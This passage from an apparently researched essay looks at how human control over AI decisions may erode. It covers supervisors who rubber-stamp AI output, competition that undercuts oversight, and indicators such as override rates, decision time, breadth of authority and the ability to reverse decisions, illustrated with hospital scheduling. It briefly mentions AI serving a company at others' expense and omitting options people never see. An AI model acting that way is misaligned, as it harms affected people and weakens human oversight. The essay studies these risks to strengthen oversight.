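Mowshowitz thinks human supervisors could easily end up in that position. They may know that the AI makes better decisions than they do, and that their employer will replace them if they argue with it or slow it down. He also expects some people to act as fronts for AI systems, signing whatever the systems tell them to. For example, if a law required a human signature on every loan, banks could comply by hiring someone to sign ten thousand loans a day.

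Competition also makes limits on AI harder to maintain. If supervision costs a company 3% of its revenue, a rival that skips it can charge 3% less. A law can make every domestic company pay that cost, but not a foreign one. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits will probably be stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden use is, the more people gain by getting around the limit. They still recommend some limits, including required human oversight of critical decisions.

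Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on supervision being worth its cost. It often is when AI makes expensive mistakes that a supervisor can catch, because a company that skips supervision pays for those mistakes. As AI makes fewer mistakes, supervisors catch fewer per hour, and a company has less reason to pay for supervision. A company also has less reason to supervise an AI system that serves it well at other people's expense, and a legal requirement matters most in that case.

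### Other indicators of control

RAND suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, how wide the AI's authority is, and whether the organisation could return decisions to people. The table compares these indicators with the throughput ratio.

| Indicator | What it could show | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput ratio | How much of the work machines do | Many figures for tokens, trades and posts |
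| Override rate | Whether people act on their disagreements with AI | Some figures for coding agents and content appeals |
| Time to decide | Whether people can think before an outcome is final | Some experiments, and records of trading failures |
| Width of authority | What AI can do without asking | Mostly in companies' private permission settings |
| Cost and time of reversal | Whether people could take decisions back | Very little |

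People probably quote the throughput ratio because it is the easiest of these to measure. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the loss of human decision-making, and RAND's interview gives no figures for the trends it recommends watching.

A low override rate is ambiguous. Users of Claude Code approve the vast majority of its permission requests, which could mean that most of the requests are fine or that people have stopped reading them. Suppose one AI system gives bad advice 10% of the time and people catch a fifth of it, while another gives bad advice 2% of the time and people catch all of it. If people never reject good advice, both systems have an override rate of 2%. An employer can tell these cases apart by planting known errors to test reviewers. This test wouldn't reveal agenda control, because people can't override the omission of an option they have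 never heard of.

A rising override rate isn't necessarily a good sign. The AI may have become worse, or people may be rejecting good advice because they dislike it. An organisation learns most from the override rate when it also records who turned out to be right.

Averages can hide a shortage of time. Suppose a benefits office gives its staff ten minutes for each case. Ninety cases in a hundred take two minutes and the other ten take an hour, so the average is only 7.8 minutes and the staff seem to have enough time. But if the software applies its own recommendation after ten minutes, they can never finish considering the ten hard cases. A better measure would be the share of important cases in which people had as much time as they needed, although it wouldn't show whether they used that time.

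The breadth of AI systems' authority is hard to judge by examining each system alone. One program may rank a warehouse's job applicants, another may assign shifts, and a third may score the workers' performance. Each has a narrow task, but together they largely determine who works there and for how long. Counting permissions can also mislead. An agent that can only reset passwords has more power than one that can edit a thousand draft documents, if the passwords protect the company's bank accounts.

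The ability to take decisions back bears most directly on permanent loss of control, and it can disappear while the other figures stay the same. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule all its operations, and starts with 20 people who could do it by hand. Each year a fifth of those still able to do it leave or forget how, so 20 × 0.8ᵗ remain after *t* years. If the hospital needs eight to manage without the AI, it drops below that number soon after the fourth year. The AI's share of the scheduling stays at 100% throughout, so the decline can't be detected from that figure.

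Going back is practical only if

time to restore human decisions ≤ time the organisation can last without the AI

If the hospital needs six months to train new schedulers but can postpone operations for only two weeks, it can't return to human scheduling in an emergency. It could still return gradually, by training people while the AI keeps working. Cost can rule out even a gradual return. If human scheduling made every operation much more expensive and other hospitals kept their AI, patients and insurers might go elsewhere.

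Good AI may make people lose their skills faster. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of a person's own situation. People who work things out for themselves add to shared knowledge. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI discourages so much learning that the harm outweighs the benefit. The model also has a tipping point, a level of shared knowledge that the community has to stay above. If the model is right, people would find it hardest to give up the AI systems that had served them best. However, this is a theoretical result in a working paper, and nobody has measured where the tipping point might be.

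A hospital could test its ability to return to manual scheduling by switching the AI off for a day, which would also give staff practice. But managers would learn little about a Monday in flu season from a drill on a quiet Sunday, and a single day wouldn't show whether staff could keep going for a month.

Separate drills can also overstate what a whole society could do. Ten hospitals in one city might each pass a drill because each can call in the same eight retired schedulers. If all ten used the same AI system and it failed everywhere at once, nine would have nobody to call.
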